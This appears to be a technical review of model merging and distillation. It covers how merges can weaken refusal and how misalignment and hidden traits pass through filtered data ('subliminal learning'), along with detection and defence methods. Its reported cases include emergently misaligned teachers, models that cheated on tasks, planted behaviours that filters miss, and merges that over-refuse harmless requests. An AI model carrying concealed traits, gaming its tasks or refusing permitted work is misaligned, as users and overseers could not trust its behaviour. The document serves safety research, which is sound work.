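- It averages only the changes that go in the chosen direction, then adds the result to the starting model, usually with a scaling factor.

The table shows an example with three weights. Trimming keeps the two largest changes in each vector, and the scaling factor is 1.

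| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Task vector A (mathematics) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Task vector B (safety) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Average of A and B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model merged with TIES | 1.4 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

At the second weight, averaging an increase of 0.5 with a decrease of 0.4 leaves a change of only 0.05. TIES applies the full increase because it is larger, so the merged model keeps all of the change that the mathematics model learned.

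The safety model's value for the second weight was 1.6. Averaging gives a merged weight of 2.05, while TIES gives 2.5, which is twice as far from the safety model's value. TIES resolves conflicts between changes in favour of the larger one. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that safety training makes changes that are small compared with the weights. If the changes from mathematics training are larger, TIES will tend to keep them over the safety changes where the two conflict.

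### Why the models need a common starting point

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then produce a network that no longer computes it. For example, a network might have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units with activation function f. The first unit reads x₁ and has output weight 1, and the second reads x₂ and has output weight −1, so the network computes f(x₁) − f(x₂). Swapping the two units along with their output weights leaves the function unchanged. But in the average of the original and swapped networks, each hidden unit reads half of x₁ and half of x₂, and both output weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

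A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴸ equivalent orderings of its units, and training from random weights settles on an arbitrary one. Researchers can search for the reordering that best matches one network to another before averaging their weights, but differences in typical activation size may still spoil the result. Fine-tuning from a shared model mostly avoids the problem, because each unit keeps the role it acquired in pretraining.

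Models with a common origin also tend to be close together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound on what averaging can cost. If ℓ is the error the models were trained to reduce, m is the midpoint between θ₁ and θ₂, and L limits how quickly the gradient of ℓ can change, then

ℓ(m) − ½(ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

The reason is that a function with this limit satisfies ℓ(θᵢ) ≥ ℓ(m) + g·(θᵢ − m) − (L/2)‖θᵢ − m‖², where g is the gradient at m. Averaging this over the two models cancels the g terms, because the models are equally far from m on opposite sides. Each model's distance from m is half of ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, so squaring it gives a factor of 1/4, which turns L/2 into L/8. Halving the distance between the models therefore cuts the worst case to a quarter.

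When two models are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, the error often stays low along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. The line between independently trained models usually passes through a region of high error, although a curved path may avoid it.

None of this guarantees safety, because the bound covers only the error that someone chose to measure, typically an average over ordinary text or the task. Changing the first few words of a few answers can turn refusals into compliance while barely affecting that average.

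### How one bad model can spoil a merge

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* and found that these methods pass on misalignment along with skills. According to Roy and colleagues, a single misaligned component could dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while perplexity and task scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only quality would not have noticed the problem. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues proposed generating artificial safety examples and choosing the merging coefficients so that the merged model also did well on them.

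A later paper, *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of the size of the effect. They merged chat models with models specialised in mathematics or code, then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench set. The table gives their results for merges of a chat model and a mathematics model, with GSM8K as the mathematics test. The last row is their own method.

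| Model | Llama 3 8B: complied (%) | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K (%) | Mistral 7B: complied (%) | Mistral 7B: GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 21.5 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 16.0 | 50.3 |

With Llama 3, the two standard merging methods produced models that were less safe than the chat model but safer than the mathematics model, as one might expect. With Mistral, both methods produced models that were less safe than either parent. So a merged model can be unsafe even when neither parent is especially unsafe, and you can't predict how it will behave by testing the parents separately.

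TIES did worse than task arithmetic here and more widely. Across seven combinations of models, TIES was never safer than task arithmetic on HarmBench, and it was less safe every time on another safety test. This fits the concern that TIES favours large changes over small ones. But Roy and colleagues found the opposite when they merged Llama 3 8B models, where TIES gave toxic output in 17.6% of cases and task arithmetic in 21.9%. One of the models they merged was trained specifically for safety, and its changes may have been large enough for TIES to keep them in more of the conflicts.

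The Llama 3 results cast doubt on the usefulness of these merges. The chat model alone did better on GSM8K than the mathematics model, and every merge did far worse than both. The case for merging chat and code models is stronger. On one programming test, the chat model solved 1% of the problems and the code model 33.6%, while their merges solved between 37.8% and 53.4%.

### Merging methods that protect safety

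Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless, and merging is a simple way to repair this. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges the weights from before and after fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task, without any safety data.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) is more selective. It needs a reference model with good safety training. As Roy and colleagues describe the rule, for each layer it measures the cosine similarity between the change from the base model to the fine-tuned model and the change from the base model to the safe reference. Layers with a similarity above a threshold keep their fine-tuned weights, and those below it take their weights from the safe model.

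The method merged 28 adapter layers in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on GSM8K scored 78.5% after merging, slightly higher than before, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original instruction-tuned model. Methods that merged every layer lost more of the skill gained from fine-tuning. However, the method relies on the assumption that safety can be handled one whole layer at a time. It also needs a reference model, which limits how well it can perform.

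LED-Merging combines several specialist models by choosing which individual weights to change. For each task, it takes a set of questions and answers and scores every weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the error. A high score means that removing the weight would probably change the answers. It selects the weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If it selects the same weight for two tasks, it applies neither task's change to that weight. In the three-weight example, if it had selected the second weight for both models, that weight would have stayed at 2.0.

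The last rule provides most of the protection, but it also lowers mathematical performance. When Ma and colleagues removed only this rule on Mistral 7B, the merged model complied with 63% of harmful requests instead of 16%, but it solved 72.9% of the GSM8K problems instead of 50.3%. With the rule, the merged model was no better at GSM8K than the chat model, although it kept some of the gain on a harder mathematics test (14.2%, against 9.7% for the chat model and 27.3% for the mathematics model). Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that the method preserves 95% of utility performance, but their three-way merge on Llama 3 kept only about 66% of the mathematics model's GSM8K score.

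A low rate of compliance can also mean that the model is broken. Ma and colleagues point out that some merges made by other methods could no longer follow instructions. They did not score those merges for safety, because a model that gives no useful answers won't give harmful ones either. The same effect may partly explain their best safety result, 4% compliance for a merge of three 13B models. That model passed only 17.7% of one set of programming tests, less than any of its components scored on that set, although it solved 46.4% of the GSM8K problems.

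AlignMerge, the method of Roy and colleagues, treats merging as an optimisation problem. It looks for the change δ to an instruction-tuned model that makes the sum of three terms as small as possible:

- The distance term pulls δ towards the task vectors of the models being merged.
- The alignment term penalises movement in directions that strongly affect how the model handles safety prompts. The method finds these directions from the model's gradients on such prompts.
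- The budget term applies if a measure of alignment falls below a set level, for instance 95% of its original value, and grows with the square of the shortfall.

Suppose a specialist's task vector is 2 along one direction, and a merge that changes the weights by δ along that direction incurs a safety penalty of 4δ². Minimising (δ − 2)² + 4δ² gives δ = 0.4, so the merge applies only a fifth of the specialist's change. In a direction with no penalty, it applies the whole change.

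Roy and colleagues measure distance with the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to parameter changes in each direction. They present this as a main advantage over ordinary averaging. But their derivation shows that, for the first term alone, the matrix doesn't affect the best δ. It is the same for every specialist, so it cancels, and the best δ is the weighted average of the task vectors. The protection must come from the other two terms and from the choice of weights, which favours better-aligned components.

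Their results for Llama 3 8B are strong:

| Model | Toxic output (%) | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety model | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Better of two specialists | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 |

Removing AlignMerge's alignment term raised the toxicity rate to 14.7%, and removing its budget term raised it to 13.9%, so both seem to help. One of the reported alignment scores is less informative because the budget term optimises that same measure, but the toxicity rate is a separate test and supports the same ranking. AlignMerge seems to lose very little ability compared with LED-Merging, but in this set-up even the plain average nearly matched the specialists. The merges that Ma and colleagues tried were much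 more destructive, and nobody has shown that AlignMerge would do as well on those.

These methods can also make a model over-safe, meaning that it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging techniques did not resolve the conflict between improving safety and reducing over-safety. A low compliance rate on HarmBench would not reveal over-safety.

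### Merging back towards the base model

Hu and colleagues merged instruction-tuned models with their base models to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. They measured calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version.

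One paper merged a base model with its instruction-tuned version at a series of weights, mostly using SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. With 40% of the weight on the instruction-tuned version, the merged model's accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the tuned model, and its calibration gap was 0.22. For larger models, the paper suggests an even mixture as a simple default.

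In an appendix, Hu and colleagues also tested safety along the way. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and a higher score means the model knows more. The table shows both scores and an instruction-following score for Gemma 3 12B.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | Instructions followed (%) | ToxiGen | WMDP |
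|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.8 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Moving a tenth of the way towards the base model removed about two thirds of the safety gain on ToxiGen. The even mixture scored the same as the base model, and scores hardly changed between the two, which may mean that they had reached the lowest level the test can measure.

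Hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, stayed roughly the same after merging. Instruction tuning had left most of that knowledge in place, so merging had little to restore. The result is only partly reassuring, because WMDP does not test whether a model will help someone use what it knows.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging the base model with its instruction-tuned version adds no new risk, because the result is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download.

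Their own figures for Qwen 2.5 7B don't quite support this. The base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, and all nine merges scored lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. The differences are small and might not matter in practice, but they are all in the wrong direction. On WMDP, the highest merge scored 62.5, above both the base model (60.8) and the tuned model (58.4).

A bigger problem with the argument is that harm depends on ability as well as restraint. The Gemma base model follows about a fifth of instructions and is awkward to use for anything. A merge with 90% of the weight on the tuned model follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model and solves 55% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 16% for the base. But it has lost most of the measured protection against toxicity, so it could be more useful than either the base or the tuned model to someone who wants harmful help. Hu and colleagues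 did not measure refusal of harmful requests, so it is unclear how far this holds.

When a company replaces its instruction-tuned model with a merge, the merge should be compared with that model rather than with the base model. Customers were using the instruction-tuned model, so a less safe merge leaves them worse off, however unsafe the base model was. Hu and colleagues warn that any merge needs thorough safety testing before use.

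The argument applies only to merges between a base model and its own fine-tuned version. A third component can introduce a fault that neither of them has, which can make the merged model less safe than the public base model. For example, an adapter that has made a model emergently misaligned becomes an ordinary task vector once it is added to the weights, and a user who downloads it for its medical knowledge may merge it without knowing about the misalignment. A component could also carry a deliberately planted behaviour, although merging sometimes dilutes such behaviours and some researchers use it as a defence.

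### Who has to test a merged model

The developers of the original models have each tested, at most, their own model. Only the person who merges the models can test the merged model before others use it, but the law seldom requires such testing.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat anyone whose modification passes the one-third compute threshold as the provider of a new model. That provider's duties cover only the modification and mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most capable models, those classed as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them for serious risks.

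Merging uses far less compute than the threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. Combining two models with 8 billion weights each takes a few operations per weight, or tens of billions in total. Training one such model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, at the usual estimate of six per weight per token, and a third of that is more than a trillion times what the merge takes. Counting the compute used to fine-tune the components would rarely put a merge over the threshold, since fine-tuning normally uses a small fraction of what pretraining does.

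Compute is easy to measure, and a threshold based on it spares people who make minor adaptations from heavy paperwork. But it can miss a risky merge, just as it can miss a knowledge edit. The Mistral merge that complied with 62% of harmful requests and the one that complied with 16% both fall far below the threshold. A rule based on behaviour would require the same harmful-request tests on the components and the merged model, plus some ordinary requests to check that the merged model still works.

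## Distillation and the transfer of hidden traits

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so the two models do not need to share an architecture, as they do in basic merging. Developers use distillation to build small models that behave like large ones and to pass abilities from one generation of models to the next. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that it can also pass on preferences and misalignment through text unrelated to either, an effect they called subliminal learning.

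### Learning from probabilities and from text

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂, … and T is a number called the temperature, token i has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who popularised distillation in 2015, trained with a temperature (T) above 1 so that unlikely tokens would count for more. Suppose a model is continuing a list of numbers and gives four candidates the probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 at T = 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of each and rescales them to about 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11, which almost triples the probability of the least likely number.

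The student's error is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and its own probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose the student has the four probabilities above at T = 1, and a teacher told to love owls has 0.64, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08. The first two terms of the loss are zero, and the other two add up to 0.12 ln(0.12/0.16) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.04) ≈ 0.021. The gradient for each of the student's logits is q − p, or (0, 0, 0.04, −0.04), so a training step makes the third number less likely and the fourth more likely. The student learns from these differences even though it and the teacher already agree on the most likely answer.

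A student trained on text gets only the one token that the teacher sampled at each position. Its error there is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave that token. In 100 samples, this teacher would pick the fourth number about 8 times instead of 4. The average gradient is the same as with full probabilities, but it takes many samples to distinguish the difference from chance.

In a third form, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. Training lowers the average of ln q − ln p over the student's tokens, where q and p are the probabilities that the student and teacher give each token. This makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the teacher does. Askin and colleagues compared all three forms, which require different kinds of access to the teacher.

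| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Teacher | The text | Outputs only |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | The probability of every possible token | Full output probabilities, in practice usually the weights |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The probability of each token the student wrote | The weights, or an interface that scores submitted text |

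### A preference passed on through numbers

The standard subliminal learning experiment uses one open model as both teacher and student. The experimenter tells the teacher in a system prompt that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, then asks it to continue lists of numbers. The experimenter collects 30,000 answers and discards any that are not plain lists in the requested format. The student, which is the same model without the system prompt, is then trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists through a low-rank adapter. After training, the student names owls more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

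That rise might come from training on numbers of any kind, so experimenters also train a control student on lists that the same model generated without the owl prompt.

Cloud and colleagues reported similar results when they replaced the numbers with computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when they fine-tuned the teachers instead of prompting them. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned too. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that when Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the trait, neither a language model acting as judge nor a model given the lists as examples in its prompt could identify it. Shuffling the numbers within each answer greatly weakened the effect, so their order must carry part of the signal.

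### Why matching any output can pull the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step, and its core is a short calculation. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let δ be the teacher's own weight change, for instance from learning to love owls. For an input x, let f(x, θ) be the model's list of outputs and J the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. If δ is small,

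f(x, θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Jδ.

The student starts at θ₀ and tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, the outputs differ by Jδ, so the gradient is −JᵀJδ. A gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by Δ = ηJᵀJδ, and the inner product of this change with the teacher's is

δ·Δ = η δᵀJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The input x can be anything, including a request for numbers. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs for x. If KL divergence replaces squared distance, J refers to the logits and the inner product becomes η times the variance of the entries of Jδ under the model's starting probabilities. This can't be negative either.

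If the teacher got δ from one small gradient step that reduced some error L, then δ = −ε∇L for a small positive ε. To first order, the student's step Δ changes L by ∇L·Δ = −(δ·Δ)/ε, which is zero or negative because the result above gives δ·Δ ≥ 0. The student therefore gets no worse at the teacher's task, and usually gets better, without seeing an example of it.

A model with two weights and output x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ illustrates this. If the teacher's weights change by δ = (1, 2), its output on the input (1, −1) falls by 1, so the student's step is η(−1, 1). The student's first weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the step with δ is η(−1 + 2) = η, which is positive. On the input (2, −1), the teacher's output does not change, so the student's weights do not change either.

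*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Training the teacher to classify digits also changes some extra outputs that the training does not target. The student is trained only to match those extra outputs on random noise, yet it classifies real digits well above chance. In the paper's experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student had the same starting weights.

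Language models depart from several of the guarantee's assumptions. For example, the guarantee covers only the first training step, but training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a larger change to the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers over long training. Li and colleagues argue that part of the student's movement stays aligned with the teacher over many steps, though other terms also appear, which may be positive or negative.

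The training algorithm also affects whether the student moves toward the teacher. Most developers use Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If Adam tripled the first component of the step in the two-weight example, the step would be η(−3, 1) and the inner product would be −η, so the student would move away from the teacher.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found transfer in language models when they trained adapters with Adam. They found none with plain gradient descent or when they trained all the weights, although these conditions are closest to those the theorem assumes. In plain gradient descent, a few adapter weights had such large gradients that they swamped the trait's signal. Another group reports transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could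 not reproduce this result.

Most experiments also use a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt. The teacher's weight change is then zero, so the theorem does not directly apply. The proof shows only that a trait can transfer through unrelated data, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in a given language model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, go further than the proof when they take the theorem to mean that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait.

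### The September 2026 reproduction

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the number experiment with the original code. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, and trained students from up to five random seeds for each trait. They could not repeat the experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers that fine-tuning service.

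On Qwen, the results for ten animals broadly matched those of Cloud and colleagues, with slightly larger effects for eagle, panda and phoenix. The model's initial preference for dragons was higher than in the original study, and it rose further in absolute terms. But students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that loved Trump. Preferences for actors also seemed to transfer more strongly than those for animals, but that difference was not statistically significant.

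The researchers then replaced the numbers with chess moves that continued real openings. The traits still passed on, but more weakly, especially on Qwen. The filter checked only the notation, so many of the moves were probably illegal, and this noise may explain some of the drop. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, lists of one-digit numbers, which leave a teacher less room to vary, passed on every animal preference except the one for pandas more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers did.

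Transfer was strongest on Qwen and weaker on Gemma. Ministral showed almost none for any trait or task, but it may still be susceptible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studied other models that showed no transfer under the standard recipe. Some acquired the trait when the experimenters trained only the table that turns tokens into activations, or added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt. Nobody has reported trying either change on Ministral.

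Training on number lists changed more than the students' favourites. In the animal experiments, the share of Qwen's answers that simply named an animal, as requested, fell from about 99% to 50%. When asked for their favourite politician, the original Qwen model and its control student declined to answer 20% to 25% of the time. Students of teachers that favoured a particular politician declined less often, so the number lists had weakened a refusal even though no one had trained the model to accept such questions.

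### What carries the signal

An early explanation was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. If so, transfer should stop when those numbers are removed from the training data, but Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that it continues. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. If the signal is there, a student should lose most of the trait when training ignores those positions, and masking them did reduce transfer. This locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how training on a few unusual numbers makes a student like owls.

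Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar shift. They measured the teacher's shift by comparing its activations with and without the trait in the prompt. When they removed the shift while the teacher generated its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reset the student's learned shift after training, more than half of the trait disappeared.

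This account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the activations never made the model name those animals, and no student acquired those preferences. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect correlated with the strength of the transfer at 0.75. The main exception was the peacock. Its vector steered the model well, but the preference needed ten passes through the data to transfer instead of two.

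*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a shift could build up. It defines a training answer's preference gap as the answer's log-probability under the trait prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. In the example of the four numbers, the gap is ln(0.08/0.04) ≈ 0.69 for the fourth number and −0.29 for the third. Its average over the teacher's own draws is 0.021, the KL divergence calculated above. A KL divergence can't be negative, so a teacher's answers favour its trait on average even when many individual answers do not.

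If this is right, the student's change should be hard to predict from one answer but much easier to predict from thousands. For single examples, the preference gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the student's movement along the trait direction after one step. When Liu and colleagues trained ten students on examples grouped by gap, the correlation with movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase is expected, because group averages nearly always correlate better than single cases. Stronger evidence is that Qwen students trained on the examples with the largest gaps also showed more of the trait. On Llama 3.1 8B, only the top group of the owl examples had a clear advantage.

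Hadley and Gultepe argue that a model's preference for owls affects the numbers it writes mostly through accidental connections in the weights, rather than through meaningful associations, such as a model that loves cats writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They predicted that adding random noise to the weights would strengthen transfer if teacher and student had the same noise, because it creates more accidental connections for them to share. The noise increased the change in preference by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. If transfer had depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it.

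One of Hadley and Gultepe's results seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. When they biased the teacher with a steering vector, the student learned that vector, but when they used a system prompt instead, the student acquired the preference without its activations moving in the direction of their animal vector. However, they computed the animal vector from requests for information about each animal, while Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the teacher's system prompt, so a student could imitate the prompt's effect without moving along Hadley and Gultepe's vector. Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector on data from prompted teachers, which is harder to reconcile with a single fixed shift.

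Their account has difficulty explaining results for related traits. They expect similar prompts, such as one about tigers and one about lions, to produce number lists that are not especially alike. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how a teacher with one trait changed the student's probabilities for 30 traits of the same kind, and found that the effects spread to related traits. A teacher with a preference for emerald raised the probability of green more than that of emerald, and teachers with similar traits changed the choice of numbers in similar ways.

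In 75.3% of the 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so an auditor who tests only for the suspected trait may underestimate what a student has acquired. The teacher's trait still gained the most in 24.7% of cases, far above the 3.3% expected if all 30 traits had equal chances.

Zhao and Zhong also tested which measurements predict the whole pattern of transfer, in 12 settings on Qwen. Two measures based on entangled tokens predicted it poorly, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. The similarity of the changes in number choice was a better predictor, at 0.28 to 0.72. The effect of adding the teacher's activation shift to the student was better still in every setting, at 0.35 to 0.81.

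The activation shift is therefore the best-supported account of what the student learns, and it can also accommodate the evidence for accidental connections. Blank and colleagues point out that a shift towards owls has some effects that make sense, such as more talk of owls, and others peculiar to one model, such as producing the number seven slightly more often. Filtering removes the first kind but leaves the second in the data, where a student with the same internal connections can learn from it.

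### Misaligned teachers with harmless data

Askin and colleagues replaced the owl-loving teacher with emergently misaligned teachers, which they had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad answers. They distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the original model on harmless prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove misaligned answers from the teacher's text. The table gives average rates of misaligned answers for students based on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

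| Method | General prompts (%) | Mathematics problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The 1,200 general prompts in each pass through the data had a much larger effect than the 7,500 mathematics problems. Some of that effect may be ordinary imitation, because an answer to a general question can be slightly worse than it should be and still pass a filter. A solution to a mathematics problem leaves much less room for this, so the last column is closer to pure subliminal learning.

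The on-policy results are harder to attribute to bad text, because the student wrote all of it. The experimenters also removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the text. After three passes through the prompts, the student was as misaligned as it had been without the filter.

In another test, the students trained on the correct answers that came with the mathematics problems, and the misaligned teacher supplied only its probabilities for each token. A developer could check all the text in such data and find nothing wrong. The students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the answers. (The paper gives 31.8% elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up.)

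The teacher also determined where the misalignment appeared. When a teacher that had learned to tutor badly in medicine supplied the probabilities, students gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time across four kinds of prompt. This rate changed little whether that teacher or one misaligned on sports summaries had written the text. When the sports teacher supplied the probabilities, the rate was 13% to 16%. An aligned teacher could also realign a student even when the text used for distillation consisted of bad answers. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data.

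### Transfer between different models and in agents

The theorem requires a shared starting point, and transfer between unrelated models is usually weak. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each write 40,000 lists as an owl-loving teacher. They then trained every model on lists from every teacher, using the 10,000 that the student scored as most characteristic of the trait. The preference for owls reached 10.4% in Qwen, 6.8% in Llama and 29.3% in Gemma when the teacher was the same model, but never passed 2.2% when the teacher was a different model. With malicious teachers, the rate of harmful answers was 45.2% when Qwen taught Qwen and below 1% for all pairs of different models.

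Blank and colleagues steered a model with its own vector for a trait and checked whether this helped it predict number lists from a teacher with that trait. The vector helped with lists from the same model, but OLMo 3 7B's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's lists worse. The researchers propose that each model has its own accidental connections, so a student learning from a different model has little to gain from adopting the trait.

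Using a different base model for the student does not fully prevent traits from transferring. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and others in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered many subjects. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents' actions. These records contain choices and habits as well as number frequencies, so a student may be copying visible behaviour that the filter missed, though the developer would face the same problem either way. Askin and colleagues mention a related case from production training, where removing the episodes in which a model had cheated on its tasks did not prevent later misalignment.

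### Finding and blocking a hidden trait

A filter examines one answer at a time, but the signal may lie in how often harmless tokens appear across thousands of answers. In the example of the four numbers, no single list looks suspicious if the teacher chooses an unlikely number 8% of the time instead of 4%. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by teachers with a trait from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

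A better detector, SALVE by Hu and colleagues, uses the original model to search for the system prompt under which that model would have been most likely to generate the data. In theory, with enough unfiltered data, this is the teacher's prompt, because any other prompt adds a positive KL divergence to the error. SALVE first finds a set of activations that acts as a system prompt and fits the data. It then prompts the model to describe them in words, and builds up the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

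On lists from Qwen teachers, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. It also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student. It was less reliable when a steering vector had created the trait. For those datasets, Hadley and Gultepe found that the original model's average gradient correlated with the steering vector, though its activations on the data revealed nothing. Both methods need the weights of the teacher's base model, which a buyer of training data may not have.

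Someone who already suspects a particular trait can limit it during training. Liu and colleagues measure the student's movement along the trait direction, c, with a fixed set of test prompts, and add a penalty when c leaves a narrow band between two limits, a and b:

λ[max(0, c − b)² + max(0, a − c)²].

Inside the band the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. The table shows how often the students displayed each trait.

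| Model and trait | Before training (%) | Ordinary distillation (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama, owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 |

The results without the penalty varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.7 points for whales, so the averages are rough. The penalty barely affected accuracy on the number task for Qwen but lowered it by about four points for Llama. A KL penalty that discouraged all changes to Qwen lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it was strong enough to suppress malicious answers as well. Another option is inoculation prompting, which puts the trait into the student's system prompt during training. Both this method and the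 penalty along the trait direction require the developer to know which trait to look for.

Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait from weight changes alone. They fine-tune separate copies of the same base model on several datasets that come from one teacher but cover different tasks. They assume that the trait adds nearly the same weight change in each run, while the changes for skills vary with the task. Their estimate is S⁻¹m, where m is the average weight change and S is a matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets.

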